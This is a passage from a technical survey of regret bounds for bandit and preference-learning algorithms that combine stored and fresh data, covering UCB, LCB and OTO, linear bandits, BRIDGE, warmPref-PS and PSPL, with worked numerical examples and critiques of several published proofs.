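To generate text, PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that falls as the other policies disagree. Generation is therefore slower on prompts where the subsets favor different answers. Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee that requires no knowledge of where the data came from, but it covers only finite sets of prompts and answers with no shared structure. They also report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion.

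All of these guarantees assume the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average, and Huang and colleagues prove that covering that one policy is no longer enough. The stored comparisons must also contain information about the policies that might compete with it.

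## How do stored data reduce exploration in a bandit?

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. A learner that doesn't know which is better compares them $n$ times and picks the one that wins more often. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, bounds the chance of picking B by

$$e^{-2n(0.6-0.5)^2}=e^{-0.02n}$$

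This bound falls to 5% at about $n=150$, so a learner with 100 stored comparisons of A and B needs to collect only about 50 more. The bound is conservative, since the actual chance of error is close to 5% after about 65 comparisons, but most regret theorems count comparisons using conservative bounds like this one.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference means a reward difference of 0.41, so each round that shows both answers adds 0.2 to cumulative regret. Collecting all 150 comparisons adds about 30, and collecting 50 adds about 10. The learner then shows only A, which adds no more regret if it picked correctly.

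The calculation assumes that the stored and fresh comparisons come from the same source, as they do throughout this section. (When the two sources are far apart, *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) recommends ignoring the stored data.) It also assumes that the learner knows the preference is 60%, because otherwise the learner can't tell that 150 comparisons are enough. Bandit algorithms avoid this second assumption by using confidence bounds.

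### Pooled confidence bounds

The classical results concern numerical rewards. Every theorem from here through the discussion of short and long horizons assumes that the learner observes a reward for each arm pull, in both the stored and the fresh data.

Suppose the store holds $m_i$ scores for arm $i$, and fresh pulls have since raised the total to $S_i$. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, pool the stored and fresh scores into a single average $\bar x_i$ and give each of the $K$ arms the upper bound

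$$U_i=\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2S_i}}$$

where $\delta$ sets how often the bounds may fail. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm pulls the arm with the highest $U_i$ in each round. This is optimism, because an arm with few scores has a wide margin and gets the benefit of the doubt. Stored scores narrow the margin exactly as fresh ones do.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the mean reward of the best arm and that of arm $i$. While the bounds hold, UCB stops pulling arm $i$ once the arm has about $2\log(K/\delta)/\Delta_i^2$ scores in total, and every stored score counts towards that number. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, point out why this makes a plain bandit easy to analyse: the regret is just the number of pulls of each inferior arm times its gap. The bound that Sentenac and colleagues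 prove follows directly:

$$R_T\le\sum_{i}\Delta_i\left(\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{\Delta_i^2}-m_i\right)_{+}+\sum_i\Delta_i$$

The subscript $+$ replaces a negative number with zero.

To keep the bounds valid over more rounds, the learner must choose a smaller $\delta$, so $\log(K/\delta)$ grows logarithmically with $T$. Without stored data, regret therefore does too. If the stored data already include $2\log(K/\delta)/\Delta_i^2$ scores for every inferior arm, the first sum vanishes and the remaining regret does not depend on $T$. Sentenac and colleagues credit this result to Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), who showed in *Multi-Armed Bandit Problems with History* that a logarithmic amount of stored data reduces regret from logarithmic to constant.

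The amount of stored data required grows with the horizon, the number of rounds the learner will play. A fixed amount of stored data can lower the regret bound by at most $\sum_i m_i\Delta_i$, and over a long enough horizon the regret grows logarithmically again.

### Which stored scores help?

If three arms have gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and $\log(K/\delta)=20$, the bound without stored data allows 4,000 pulls of the second arm and 160 of the third, for a total regret of 480. A thousand stored scores for the second arm lower that total by 100. A thousand for the third arm lower it by 80, and 840 of them are not needed. A thousand for the best arm don't lower it at all, because pulling the best arm adds no regret.

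The ideal store would therefore concentrate on the arms just below the best, but whoever collects the data rarely knows which those are. An even spread is the safe choice. Sentenac and colleagues report a finding by Bu and others (2022) that only balanced data achieve the best possible reduction in regret. Their own worst-case bound for UCB has a leading term proportional to

$$\max_{J}\;T\sqrt{\frac{|J|}{T+\sum_{j\in J}m_j}}$$

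where $J$ ranges over all sets of arms, so the least-tested group of arms determines the result. With 20 arms, 2,000 stored scores and 200 fresh rounds, this term is 2.3 times as large when the scores cover only ten arms as when they cover all 20 evenly.

The right store also depends on the measure of success. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, study a general method that adds $N_0$ stored trajectories with numerical rewards to $N_1$ fresh ones. It explores optimistically on the pooled data and, if the aim is a good final policy, chooses that policy pessimistically at the end. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the two bounds are

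$$\text{simple regret}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_{*}+N_1}},\qquad \text{cumulative regret}\approx\frac{N_1}{\sqrt{N_0/C_{-}+N_1}}$$

Here $C_*$ measures how poorly the stored data cover the optimal policy, and $C_-$ measures how poorly they cover the suboptimal ones. Both are at least 1.

To see the reason for the difference in a plain bandit, suppose the stored data include many scores for the best arm and none for the others. The best arm then has a high lower bound, so a pessimistic choice is already good. But to be sure that this arm is best, a learner must still try the others, and each trial adds to its cumulative regret.

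If $C_-$ is 10 and a learner adds 2,000 fresh trajectories to 50,000 stored ones, the stored data lower the cumulative regret bound to $\sqrt{2{,}000/7{,}000}$, or 53%, of its value without them. This factor approaches 1 as the number of fresh trajectories grows.

### Linear rewards and the stored design matrix

When arms share features, the directions in which the stored scores carry information matter more than the number of scores per arm. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, write each arm as a vector $a$ of $d$ features with mean reward $\theta^\top a$, and summarise the stored data in the matrix $V_0=\sum_a m_a\,aa^\top$. This is the matrix $\Lambda$ of the previous section with features in place of feature differences and without the constant $c$. Each fresh pull of an arm $A_t$ adds $A_tA_t^\top$ to the matrix, and $V_t$ denotes the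 matrix after $t$ rounds.

An optimistic learner's loss in round $t$ is at most a multiple of its uncertainty about the arm it pulls, $\|A_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. A pull with high uncertainty is also an informative one, which limits how often such pulls can happen. The standard calculation shows that the squares of these uncertainties, each capped at 1, add up to at most

$$2\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det V_0}$$

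and that the regret is at most proportional to the square root of $T$ times this sum. The store thus enters through a logarithm. If the store holds an amount of information $\lambda$ in some direction, and fresh pulls add an amount $x$ in the same direction, that direction contributes $\log(1+x/\lambda)$.

Suppose fresh pulls add $x=1{,}000$ in every direction. The contribution is 6.9 with $\lambda=1$, 2.4 with $\lambda=100$, and 0.095 with $\lambda=10{,}000$. The bound scales with the square root of this contribution, so the first hundredfold increase in stored information reduces it by only about 40%, and the second by a further 80%. A warm start therefore saves only a logarithmic factor while fresh data outweigh stored data in every direction, but the saving becomes large once the stored data outweigh the fresh data.

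A cruder version of the bound replaces every $\lambda$ with the smallest eigenvalue of $V_0$, so a single untested direction is enough to make the bound show no benefit from the stored data. Chandak and colleagues improve on this with an effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$, which counts the directions where stored data are sparse relative to the number of fresh rounds. The leading term of their bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. Suppose there are 20 features, 10,000 fresh rounds and arm vectors of length at most 1. If the stored data contain 1 unit of information in each of three directions and 1,000 units in each of the other 17, the effective dimension is 3, and the leading term is about 39% of what it would be if all 20 directions counted.

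A learner can also choose its fresh pulls to cover what the stored data lack. According to Chandak and colleagues, Vijayan and others (2025) do this with a D-optimal design, which chooses arms to maximize the determinant of the information matrix, and obtain near-optimal regret bounds. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that warm starts often save little because most of them ignore the quality of the stored data.

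### Short horizons and long horizons

The regret bounds above favour optimism, but optimism can be wasteful at first. Suppose the stored data cover every arm except one. An optimistic learner pulls the untested arm in the first round, even if there is no second round in which to use the result. A pessimistic learner pulls the arm with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), an arm that did well in the stored data.

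Sentenac and colleagues compare UCB and LCB on the usual regret relative to the best arm and on regret relative to the logging policy, which pulls arms in the same proportions as the store and often represents the system already in use. When the horizon is much longer than the store, UCB is better on both measures. When the horizon is short and the store is uneven, LCB is better, especially relative to the logging policy. But LCB may never try a good arm that the store missed, in which case its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

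The OTO (offline-to-online) algorithm switches between the two rules according to an exploration budget. It starts from a safe benchmark, which is the highest lower bound in the stored data minus a small allowance.

1. It finds the UCB arm and the LCB arm from the pooled data.
2. It adds up how far its exploratory pulls so far, together with the one it is considering, could have fallen below the benchmark, using current lower bounds.
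3. It sets this possible loss against the allowance from every safe pull it has made and every safe pull it could still make in the remaining rounds.
4. If the balance is positive, it pulls the UCB arm. Otherwise it pulls the LCB arm.

A parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the allowance. At $\alpha=0$ OTO is the same as LCB, and for large $\alpha$ it behaves like UCB. With a known horizon, its regret relative to the logging policy is at most $T(1+\alpha)s$, where $s=\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}\,\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}\,/\sum_i m_i$. Its regret relative to the best arm has the same form as UCB's, with a larger constant and an additional term of order $K\log(K/\delta)/(\alpha s)$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore weakens the guarantee relative to the logging policy and strengthens the one relative to the best arm.

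Sentenac and colleagues tested the algorithms on 20 arms with rewards of 0 or 1. The stored data contained 200 pulls of each of ten arms that gave a reward half the time, and none of the other ten. In one version, all the untested arms gave a reward 25% of the time, and LCB had the lowest regret over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. In the other version, one untested arm gave a reward 75% of the time. LCB did not find it, so its regret grew by 0.25 a round, but over 200 rounds this was still less than the regret from UCB's exploration. Over 2,000 rounds, UCB had much lower regret than LCB.

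OTO's results lay between those of the other two. With $\alpha=0.2$, as in the test, the allowance for the whole run is about 15 units of reward over 200 rounds and about 171 over 2,000. OTO ran out of budget in the short runs and fell back on LCB, but it never needed to do so in the long run with the good untested arm. The guarantee relative to the logging policy is too loose to explain this success, since it permits a loss of about 0.51 a round over 2,000 rounds when the logging policy earns only 0.5.

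In a second test, Sentenac and colleagues used click records from Avazu, a mobile advertising company, with competing prediction models as the arms. When one of the new models was better than the model that had produced the stored data, LCB earned more over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over 300,000. OTO came close to the better of the two in both cases.

Chandak and colleagues extend the idea to linear rewards with an algorithm called LinOtO. Its safe arm is the LCB arm computed from the stored data. They show that this arm's reward falls short of the stored data's average by at most order $d/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of stored scores, however unevenly those scores cover the directions. Unlike OTO, LinOtO does not count possible later safe pulls toward its exploration budget. It therefore usually has to play the safe arm first to build up that budget, whereas OTO with a known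 horizon explores first.

In simulations with 100 arms, 20 features and 100 stored scores for ten suboptimal arms, LinOtO's regret was close to the pessimistic rule's over 1,000 rounds and approached the optimistic rule's over 8,000. When the stored data included the best arm, the purely pessimistic rule had almost no regret, and LinOtO had slightly more because it explored. These averages come from only five runs.

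The conflict matters most for a service that experiments on its live users. A developer who pays annotators can explore optimistically throughout and use pessimism only to choose the final model, as Huang, Li and colleagues do.

### From scores to comparisons

With comparisons, the learner has to keep a count for each pair of options. If it has $m_{ij}$ stored and $n_{ij}$ fresh comparisons between options $i$ and $j$, the margin around the observed win rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m_{ij}+n_{ij}}$. The two-option example has only one pair, so every stored comparison is useful. Twenty options form 190 pairs, so 2,000 stored comparisons spread evenly provide fewer than 11 per pair.

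The learner can rule out an option once it finds one rival that clearly beats it, even if that rival is not the best option, so it does not need to resolve every pair. A stored comparison's value therefore depends on which other options the learner still has to rule out, and the arm-by-arm accounting used for scores does not carry over directly. The Bradley-Terry model helps by letting the learner infer the result of one pair from others, but it introduces the constant $\kappa$.

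A duel also changes the trade-off between safety and exploration. Showing a trusted answer beside an untested one halves the loss if the untested answer is bad. Showing the trusted answer twice is safe but gives no information, whereas a safe pull in a bandit with scores still improves the estimate for the safe arm. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies the related problem of learning from comparisons under a baseline constraint.

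As of October 2026, there appears to be no published bound on cumulative regret for a finite-armed dueling bandit that uses both stored and fresh comparisons. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* remarks that work on dueling bandits does not use a fixed store of preferences. The closest result is in *Learning Across the Gap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proves regret bounds for two mixed cases, one where stored scores speed up a dueling bandit and one where stored comparisons speed up an ordinary bandit with fresh scores.

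In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine scores and comparisons, but both are fresh. They find that, for each arm, an efficient algorithm may incur only the smaller of the regret from learning by scores and the regret from learning by comparisons. HPO and PSPL use both stored and fresh comparisons, but their guarantees are for the final policy.

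### BRIDGE: demonstrations first, comparisons second

BRIDGE, an algorithm by Macuglia and colleagues, uses stored demonstrations rather than stored comparisons to narrow the set of candidate policies. It then uses fresh comparisons to choose among the policies that remain, and has a proven bound on cumulative regret with those comparisons.

1. From $n$ expert trajectories, it fits a policy that imitates the expert (behavioural cloning) and estimates the transitions.
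2. It keeps only the policies whose trajectories have a similar distribution to those of the imitating policy. The measure of similarity is the Hellinger distance, and the permitted distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.
3. In each round it picks the two remaining policies whose comparison would be most informative about the reward and the transitions. It runs each once, asks which trajectory is better, and discards any policy that the accumulated answers show to be worse than another.

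Any two policies that survive the second step behave alike, so their average features differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. This limits what the learner can lose by trying one of them. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ comparisons is at most

$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\!\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)}+\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

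where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that it visits at all. An expert with rare but necessary manoeuvres has a small $\gamma_{\min}$, so a learner needs more demonstrations.

The first term has the same form as the linear bandit bound, with the ratio of fresh to stored data inside a logarithm. For 200 fresh comparisons, it is about 22 with 20 stored demonstrations, 12 with 200, and 1.4 with 20,000. Here too, the saving is modest until the stored data outnumber the fresh data.

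The omitted constants are large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 90% confidence, the permitted distance (the radius) in the theorem exceeds the largest possible Hellinger distance until there are several hundred thousand demonstrations, so with fewer the second step excludes no policies. Macuglia and colleagues find in their experiments that the radius matters a good deal, because a large one constrains the search poorly and one that is too small can exclude the best policy.

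BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both behavioural cloning alone and an algorithm that learned from comparisons alone in all four test problems. Two were small discrete problems, and two were simulated control tasks, a robot arm (Reacher) and a four-legged walker (Ant). BRIDGE also narrowed the set of candidate policies faster than the comparison-only learner. More and better demonstrations improved the results, as did features that matched the true reward more closely.

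These experiments measure the regret of the policy each algorithm currently rates best, but the theorem bounds the regret of the two policies shown to the rater, so the experiments do not test the theorem directly. Each baseline also lacked one of the two data sources. A baseline that started from the cloned policy and then used comparisons without restricting its search would have tested more closely whether the restriction itself helps.

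## How can a learner allow for unreliable raters?

The bandit bounds above assume that stored and fresh data come from the same source, and BRIDGE assumes that its demonstrations come from an expert. Stored comparisons often meet neither condition. Some raters label without reading, and others read carefully but judge by the wrong criteria. A learner can still use their labels if it has a model of how raters make errors.

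warmPref-PS, which uses fresh scores, and PSPL, which uses fresh comparisons, both take this approach and share the same model of a rater. PSPL appeared at AISTATS in 2026. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, the dissertation that reprints both papers, listed warmPref-PS as a journal submission in December 2025.

### Sharpness and knowledge

In both papers the true reward is linear, so an option with features $a$ has reward $\theta^\top a$. The rater judges by a different set of weights, $\vartheta$:

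$$P(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(b\,\vartheta^\top(a-a')\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\theta,\;I/\lambda^2\big)$$

The sharpness $b$ sets how consistently the rater follows their own scores. At $b=0$ the rater chooses at random, and for very large $b$ the rater always picks the option they score higher. The knowledge $\lambda$ sets how close those scores are to the truth, since each of the rater's weights differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation $1/\lambda$. In the warmPref-PS paper, Agnihotri and colleagues call $b$ deliberateness and $\lambda$ knowledgeability. They add that when adapting a model to one user, $\lambda$ can describe how closely that user's tastes match those of the crowd that labelled the stored comparisons.

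A learner can make up for a rater's low sharpness $b$ by using more comparisons. Near a tie, the information one comparison gives about the difference in the rater's scores is proportional to $b^2$, so a rater with half the sharpness must label four times as many pairs to give the same information. Detecting a score difference of 1 takes about 20 comparisons at $b=1$ and about 1,600 at $b=0.1$, but a large store can supply that many.

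Limited knowledge is different because the rater draws $\vartheta$ once and then uses it for every pair. Comparisons depend on $\theta$ only through $\vartheta$, so the most that any number of them can do is reveal $\vartheta$ exactly. Suppose that the learner starts with a Gaussian prior on $\theta$ with covariance $\Sigma_0$. Knowing $\vartheta$ then amounts to one noisy reading of $\theta$, and for Gaussians the precisions (inverse variances) add:

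$$\text{precision of }\theta\text{ after unlimited comparisons}\;=\;\Sigma_0^{-1}+\lambda^2 I$$

With a prior variance of 1 for each weight and $\lambda=5$, the uncertainty about a weight falls from 1 to 0.196 and stops there, whether the store holds 50,000 comparisons or 50 million.

The earlier answers A and B differ only in that A includes an example, which is worth 0.2. The chance that a rater puts a negative weight on examples, and so prefers B, is 42% at $\lambda=1$, 16% at $\lambda=5$ and 2.3% at $\lambda=10$. A learner that ignores $\lambda$ will become more certain of the wrong ranking as a rater who prefers B labels more pairs.

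Adding raters can help, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that their method extends to several raters, each with their own sharpness and knowledge. If the raters' errors are independent, the $\lambda^2$ in the formula becomes the sum of their $\lambda^2$ values, so 25 raters with $\lambda=1$ can together provide as much information as one with $\lambda=5$. This fails if the raters all share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, because the model assumes errors centred on the truth.

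Fresh scores can also raise the precision above the limit, because they measure $\theta$ directly. If an option's feature vector has length 1, a score with noise of standard deviation 1 adds 1 to the precision in that vector's direction. A store from one rater therefore adds at most as much precision in each direction as $\lambda^2$ scores, or 25 scores at $\lambda=5$.

### Posterior sampling with warmPref-PS

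warmPref-PS uses posterior sampling, which means acting as if one reward function, drawn at random from current beliefs, were true.

1. Before the first round, the learner updates its Gaussian prior $\nu_0$ on the stored comparisons. The result is the informed prior $\nu_1$.
2. In each round it draws weights $\hat\theta_t$ from its current beliefs and chooses the arm with the highest reward under those weights.
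3. It observes a numerical score for that arm and updates its beliefs.

Each arm's chance of selection equals the current probability that it is the best one, so the learner explores in proportion to its uncertainty. The correct informed prior averages over everything the rater might believe:

$$\nu_1(\theta)\;\propto\;\nu_0(\theta)\int p(\vartheta\mid\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sigma\big(b\,\vartheta^\top(w_n-l_n)\big)\,d\vartheta$$

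Here $w_n$ and $l_n$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected option in stored comparison $n$. The paper's formula instead multiplies a separate probability for each comparison given $\theta$. That would be right if the rater drew a new $\vartheta$ for every pair, but then their errors would average out and the limit above would disappear. The practical version of the algorithm avoids this problem by treating $\vartheta$ as a separate unknown.

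Suppose a large store shows that the rater's weight on examples is −0.1, while the true weight is 0.2. A learner that correctly uses $\lambda=5$ believes that the true weight is about −0.096, with a standard deviation of 0.196. The weight is positive in 31% of its draws, so it often picks A over B, and the scores soon correct its belief. A learner that wrongly uses $\lambda=100$ has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Zero is ten standard deviations from its estimate, so it practically never tries A. It loses 0.2 in every round, and the scores for B cannot correct its belief because B has no example.

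### A loss with three parts

The informed prior has no closed form, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximate the draws. They first write down a loss whose minimum is the most probable pair $(\theta,\vartheta)$, given the stored comparisons and the scores $R_s$ of the arms $A_s$ chosen so far:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_1&=\tfrac12\sum_{s<t}\big(R_s-\theta^\top A_s\big)^2\\ \mathcal{L}_2&=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(b\,\vartheta^\top(w_n-l_n)\big)\\ \mathcal{L}_3&=\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\|\theta-\vartheta\|^2+\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0)\end{aligned}$$

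$\mathcal{L}_1$ fits the true weights $\theta$ to the fresh scores, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ fits the rater's weights $\vartheta$ to the stored comparisons. Only the first term of $\mathcal{L}_3$ connects them, by penalizing differences between $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ with strength $\lambda^2$. If $\lambda$ is large, the penalty keeps $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ close, and the comparisons count almost as direct evidence about $\theta$. If $\lambda$ is near zero, the comparisons have almost no effect on $\theta$.

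Minimising this loss gives a single best guess and therefore no exploration. To get a random draw, the algorithm perturbs all three parts before each round:

- It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every past score.
- It keeps each stored comparison with probability one half and drops the rest.
- It shifts the two centres in $\mathcal{L}_3$ by random draws from the prior.

The minimiser of the perturbed loss then behaves roughly like a draw from the posterior. Dropping half of the store sounds drastic, but for a large store it gives draws of about the right spread, because the variance of a fair coin's weights equals the square of their mean. The loss stays convex and does not grow with the number of arms, so the method also works with infinitely many. (Anyone implementing it should take the sign in $\mathcal{L}_2$ from the derivation in the paper's appendix, as the perturbed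 version in the main text has an error.)

### How many comparisons identify the best arm?

The sample-size theorem for warmPref-PS assumes perfect knowledge, $\lambda\to\infty$. With $K$ arms, a store identifies the best one with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if it holds more than

$$N_0=\frac{\ln K+(k_{\max}-1)\ln\ln K}{\mu_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which any arm enters a stored pair. The number $k_{\max}$ is how often each pair must appear before its better arm is clear. If the prior favours neither arm of a pair, then

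$$k_{\max}=\frac{\ln(2K^2/\varepsilon-1)}{b\,\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward between two arms.

With ten equally sampled arms, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $k_{\max}=1$, the theorem requires about 2,300 comparisons. Setting $k_{\max}=1$ assumes a nearly infallible rater, because it means $b\Delta=7.6$ and an error rate of about one in 2,000 even on the closest pair. If the closest arms differ by 0.2, the theorem requires about 4,600 comparisons at $b=10$ and 33,000 at $b=1$.

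Part of this number comes from a loose inequality. The proof requires each of the 45 possible pairs to appear $k_{\max}$ times and bounds the time this takes with Markov's inequality, which gives a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A direct calculation shows that about 300 random draws are enough to include every pair at least once with 90% probability.

In another respect, the theorem requires too few comparisons. The formula for $k_{\max}$ comes from a two-arm calculation in which the better arm wins every stored comparison, but real raters disagree about close pairs. When $b\Delta=0.1$, the two-arm version of the theorem requires 30 comparisons for 95% confidence. The better arm wins only 52.5% of comparisons, so the majority of 30 favours it only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 1,100 comparisons.

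The theorem also has no counterpart for finite $\lambda$. For a rater with $\lambda=5$, the weights alone rank A and B in the wrong order 16% of the time, so no set of stored comparisons from that rater can bring the error down to 10%.

### The regret bound

The regret theorem does allow for finite $\lambda$. Its proof builds a set of candidate arms from the store, consisting of every arm that won at least one comparison and every arm that never appeared. Let $f_1$ be an upper bound on the probability that the best arm is missing from this set, and $f_2$ an upper bound on the expected size of the set. The Bayesian cumulative regret over $T$ rounds is then at most

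$$\sqrt{T f_2\big(\ln f_2+f_1\ln(K/f_1)\big)}\;+\;2\sqrt{2\ln K}\,\big(T\tilde f_1+1\big),\qquad \tilde f_1=f_1-\tfrac1T$$

For a fixed store, the second term grows linearly with the horizon. The paper's standard simulation has ten equally sampled arms and 20 stored comparisons, with $b=10$ and $\lambda=100$. Almost all of $\tilde f_1$ is then the chance that none of the 20 pairs includes the best arm, which is $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%. The second term is about 11 for 100 rounds and 640 for 10,000. With 44 stored comparisons, the 10,000-round value falls to about 8, so the store only has to grow with the logarithm of the horizon to offset the linear growth.

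The first term is harder to reduce. In the same setting $f_2$ takes its maximum value of ten, so the bound reflects no narrowing of the choice. The total for 100 rounds is about 60, whereas the same formula gives 48 for a learner with no store if all ten arms are treated as candidates. The theorem therefore does not explain why the store helps in this setting.

For a sharper rater, $f_2$ does fall, dropping below ten at about $b=25$ and reaching 2.9 at $b=50$ with a large store. But the proof has a gap here. Every comparison has a winner, so once every pair has appeared in the store, at most one arm can be without a win. The candidate set then holds at least nine arms however good the rater is, so its expected size cannot be as low as 2.9.

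Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that regret stays constant if the store is very large and the rater is nearly perfect. This is plausible, since the set of arms that have never lost would shrink to one under such a rater. But the published proof uses a different set and does not establish the conclusion.

### Simulations with artificial raters

All tests of warmPref-PS use simulated raters that follow the model above or a simple variant of it. Unless noted otherwise, each test has 10 arms with 4 features, 20 stored comparisons and 100 rounds, and results are averaged over five runs. The main baselines are plain posterior sampling (PS) and a linear bandit method, LinTS, neither of which uses the stored comparisons. The table gives cumulative regret for different numbers of features and degrees of correlation between the arms.

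| Features | Correlation | PS | LinTS | warmPref-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 34.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 34.8 |

The store lowers regret by about 45% relative to PS in every row. These differences are many times the reported spread, which is at most 3.1.

Regret also fell as the rater's sharpness and knowledge increased. Even with only five stored comparisons from a rater with $b=5$, whom the authors call mediocre, regret was 25% to 50% lower than the baselines. A learner can reduce regret long before it has identified the best arm, so this result is consistent with the theorem's 2,300. There are only four unknown weights, and five comparisons can divide the space of possible weights into as many as 30 regions. A reliable rater's answers show which region contains their weights, which rules out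 many arms.

The raters in these tests are also better than the word "mediocre" suggests. At $b=5$ and a reward difference of 0.5, the rater picks, 92% of the time, the option they score higher. At $\lambda=100$, the rater's weights are off by about 0.01.

PS and LinTS ignore the store, so testing against them measures how much 20 stored comparisons help this learner, but not the benefit of modelling competence. The natural baseline for measuring that benefit would fit a reward model to the store, treat its labels as reliable and continue with scores. Agnihotri and colleagues considered converting the comparisons into artificial scores in this way, but decided that the change of format would make the test unfair. The only baseline that uses the store is a variant of DPO, which learns an initial reward model from the comparisons, then updates it with scores and picks a random arm in 16% of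 rounds.

An extension lets the learner request comparisons during the online phase. If the two best arms under the current draw have nearly equal rewards, the learner pays a fee to have the rater choose between them. The learner therefore uses stored comparisons, fresh comparisons and fresh scores together. The extension is presented as a preliminary experiment without theory. Because the same rater labelled the stored comparisons, the fresh ones can make the learner more certain of $\vartheta$ but cannot raise the limit set by $\lambda$.

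### When the learner misjudges its raters

warmPref-PS requires values for $b$ and $\lambda$, and a developer with 50,000 old labels knows neither. The experiments test three kinds of mistake.

In one test, the simulated rater always picked the option they scored higher, although the learner expected noisy choices. In another, the learner used a wrong value of $b$ or $\lambda$. In both, warmPref-PS still had lower regret than the baselines, though its advantage shrank as the assumed values moved further from the true ones.

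The test for $\lambda$ leaves out the dangerous error, which is to overestimate the rater's knowledge. An example is assuming $\lambda=100$ for a rater with $\lambda=5$, as in the case where the learner never tries A. In the test, the true value is 1,000, so the rater's weights are off by about 0.001, and a learner that assumes a lower value is merely too cautious.

In the remaining test, the learner estimates $b$ from the stored data, with $\lambda$ set to 10,000 to isolate the effect. Regret was higher than with the true $b$ but lower than with plain PS. One of the two estimators picks the $b$ that makes the stored labels most likely. Since the choice probabilities depend only on the product $b\vartheta$, a rater with twice the sharpness $b$ and half the weights $\vartheta$ would give each label with the same probability. The estimate therefore depends on what the learner assumes about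 the scale of the rewards.

The other estimator divides a tuned constant by the entropy of the arms in the store, which measures how evenly they are spread. But in these simulations the pairs are drawn uniformly, regardless of the rater, so this entropy carries no information about $b$. In the paper on PSPL, Agnihotri and colleagues explain the idea in terms of net counts (wins minus losses), which do depend on $b$ because a careless rater spreads wins more evenly.

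The PSPL paper acknowledges that estimating $\lambda$ from one rater's labels is not feasible. The rater draws $\vartheta$ only once, so even someone who knew both $\vartheta$ and $\theta$ exactly would have only one observation of the rater's error. The paper relies instead on the robustness found in its simulations. Labels from several raters, or a set of options with trusted scores, would give a developer more information for estimating $\lambda$.

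### PSPL: stored and fresh comparisons of trajectories

PSPL applies the same rater model to whole trajectories, so $a$ in the formula now stands for a trajectory's $d$ summary features. Its measure of success is simple regret.

1. From the stored pairs, the learner forms beliefs about the reward weights and about the transitions. The recorded states and actions inform the transitions, whichever trajectory won.
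2. In each episode it makes two independent draws from these beliefs and computes the best policy for each.
3. It runs each policy once, asks the rater which trajectory is better, and updates its beliefs.
4. After the last episode it returns the best policy for the most probable weights and transitions.

The idea comes from Top-Two Thompson Sampling, a method for finding the best arm of a bandit. Two draws lead to different policies mainly when the learner is unsure which policy is best, so the comparisons concentrate on policies that could plausibly be best. However, PSPL does not require the two policies to differ. In a bandit where one arm has a 90% probability of being best, at least 81% of rounds would compare that arm with itself, and the learner would gain no information from them.

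The practical version uses a perturbed loss like that of warmPref-PS. It keeps each stored comparison with probability 0.6 and each fresh one with probability 0.75, values chosen for performance. When data are plentiful, these probabilities make the draws narrower than the true posterior, by about 18% for stored comparisons and 42% for fresh ones. The learner therefore explores less than it would with exact posterior sampling.

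#### The simple-regret bound

For $n_s$ states, $n_a$ actions, $H$ steps, $N$ stored and $T$ fresh comparisons, the theorem bounds the Bayesian simple regret, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,n_s^2\,n_a H^3}{T}},\qquad \delta_2=2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2}+e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}$$

Here $\gamma$ is meant to be an upper bound on the chance that the rater prefers the worse of two stored trajectories. The bound on simple regret halves when the number of fresh comparisons quadruples, and it shrinks exponentially as the store grows. In the bandit case, it is of order $\sqrt{K/T}$ for $K$ arms and a fixed store. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the result as the first Bayesian simple-regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, but the proof has serious problems.

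The formula for $\gamma$ has a sign error in the term with $\lambda$. With $b=10$, four features, 1,000 stored pairs, trajectory features of total size at most 1 and a smallest reward difference of 0.1, the printed formula gives an error rate of 0.1% for a rater with $\lambda=5$, 16% at $\lambda=50$ and 37% for perfect knowledge, so raters who know more appear to make more errors. With the sign corrected, the bound at $\lambda=5$ is close to 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

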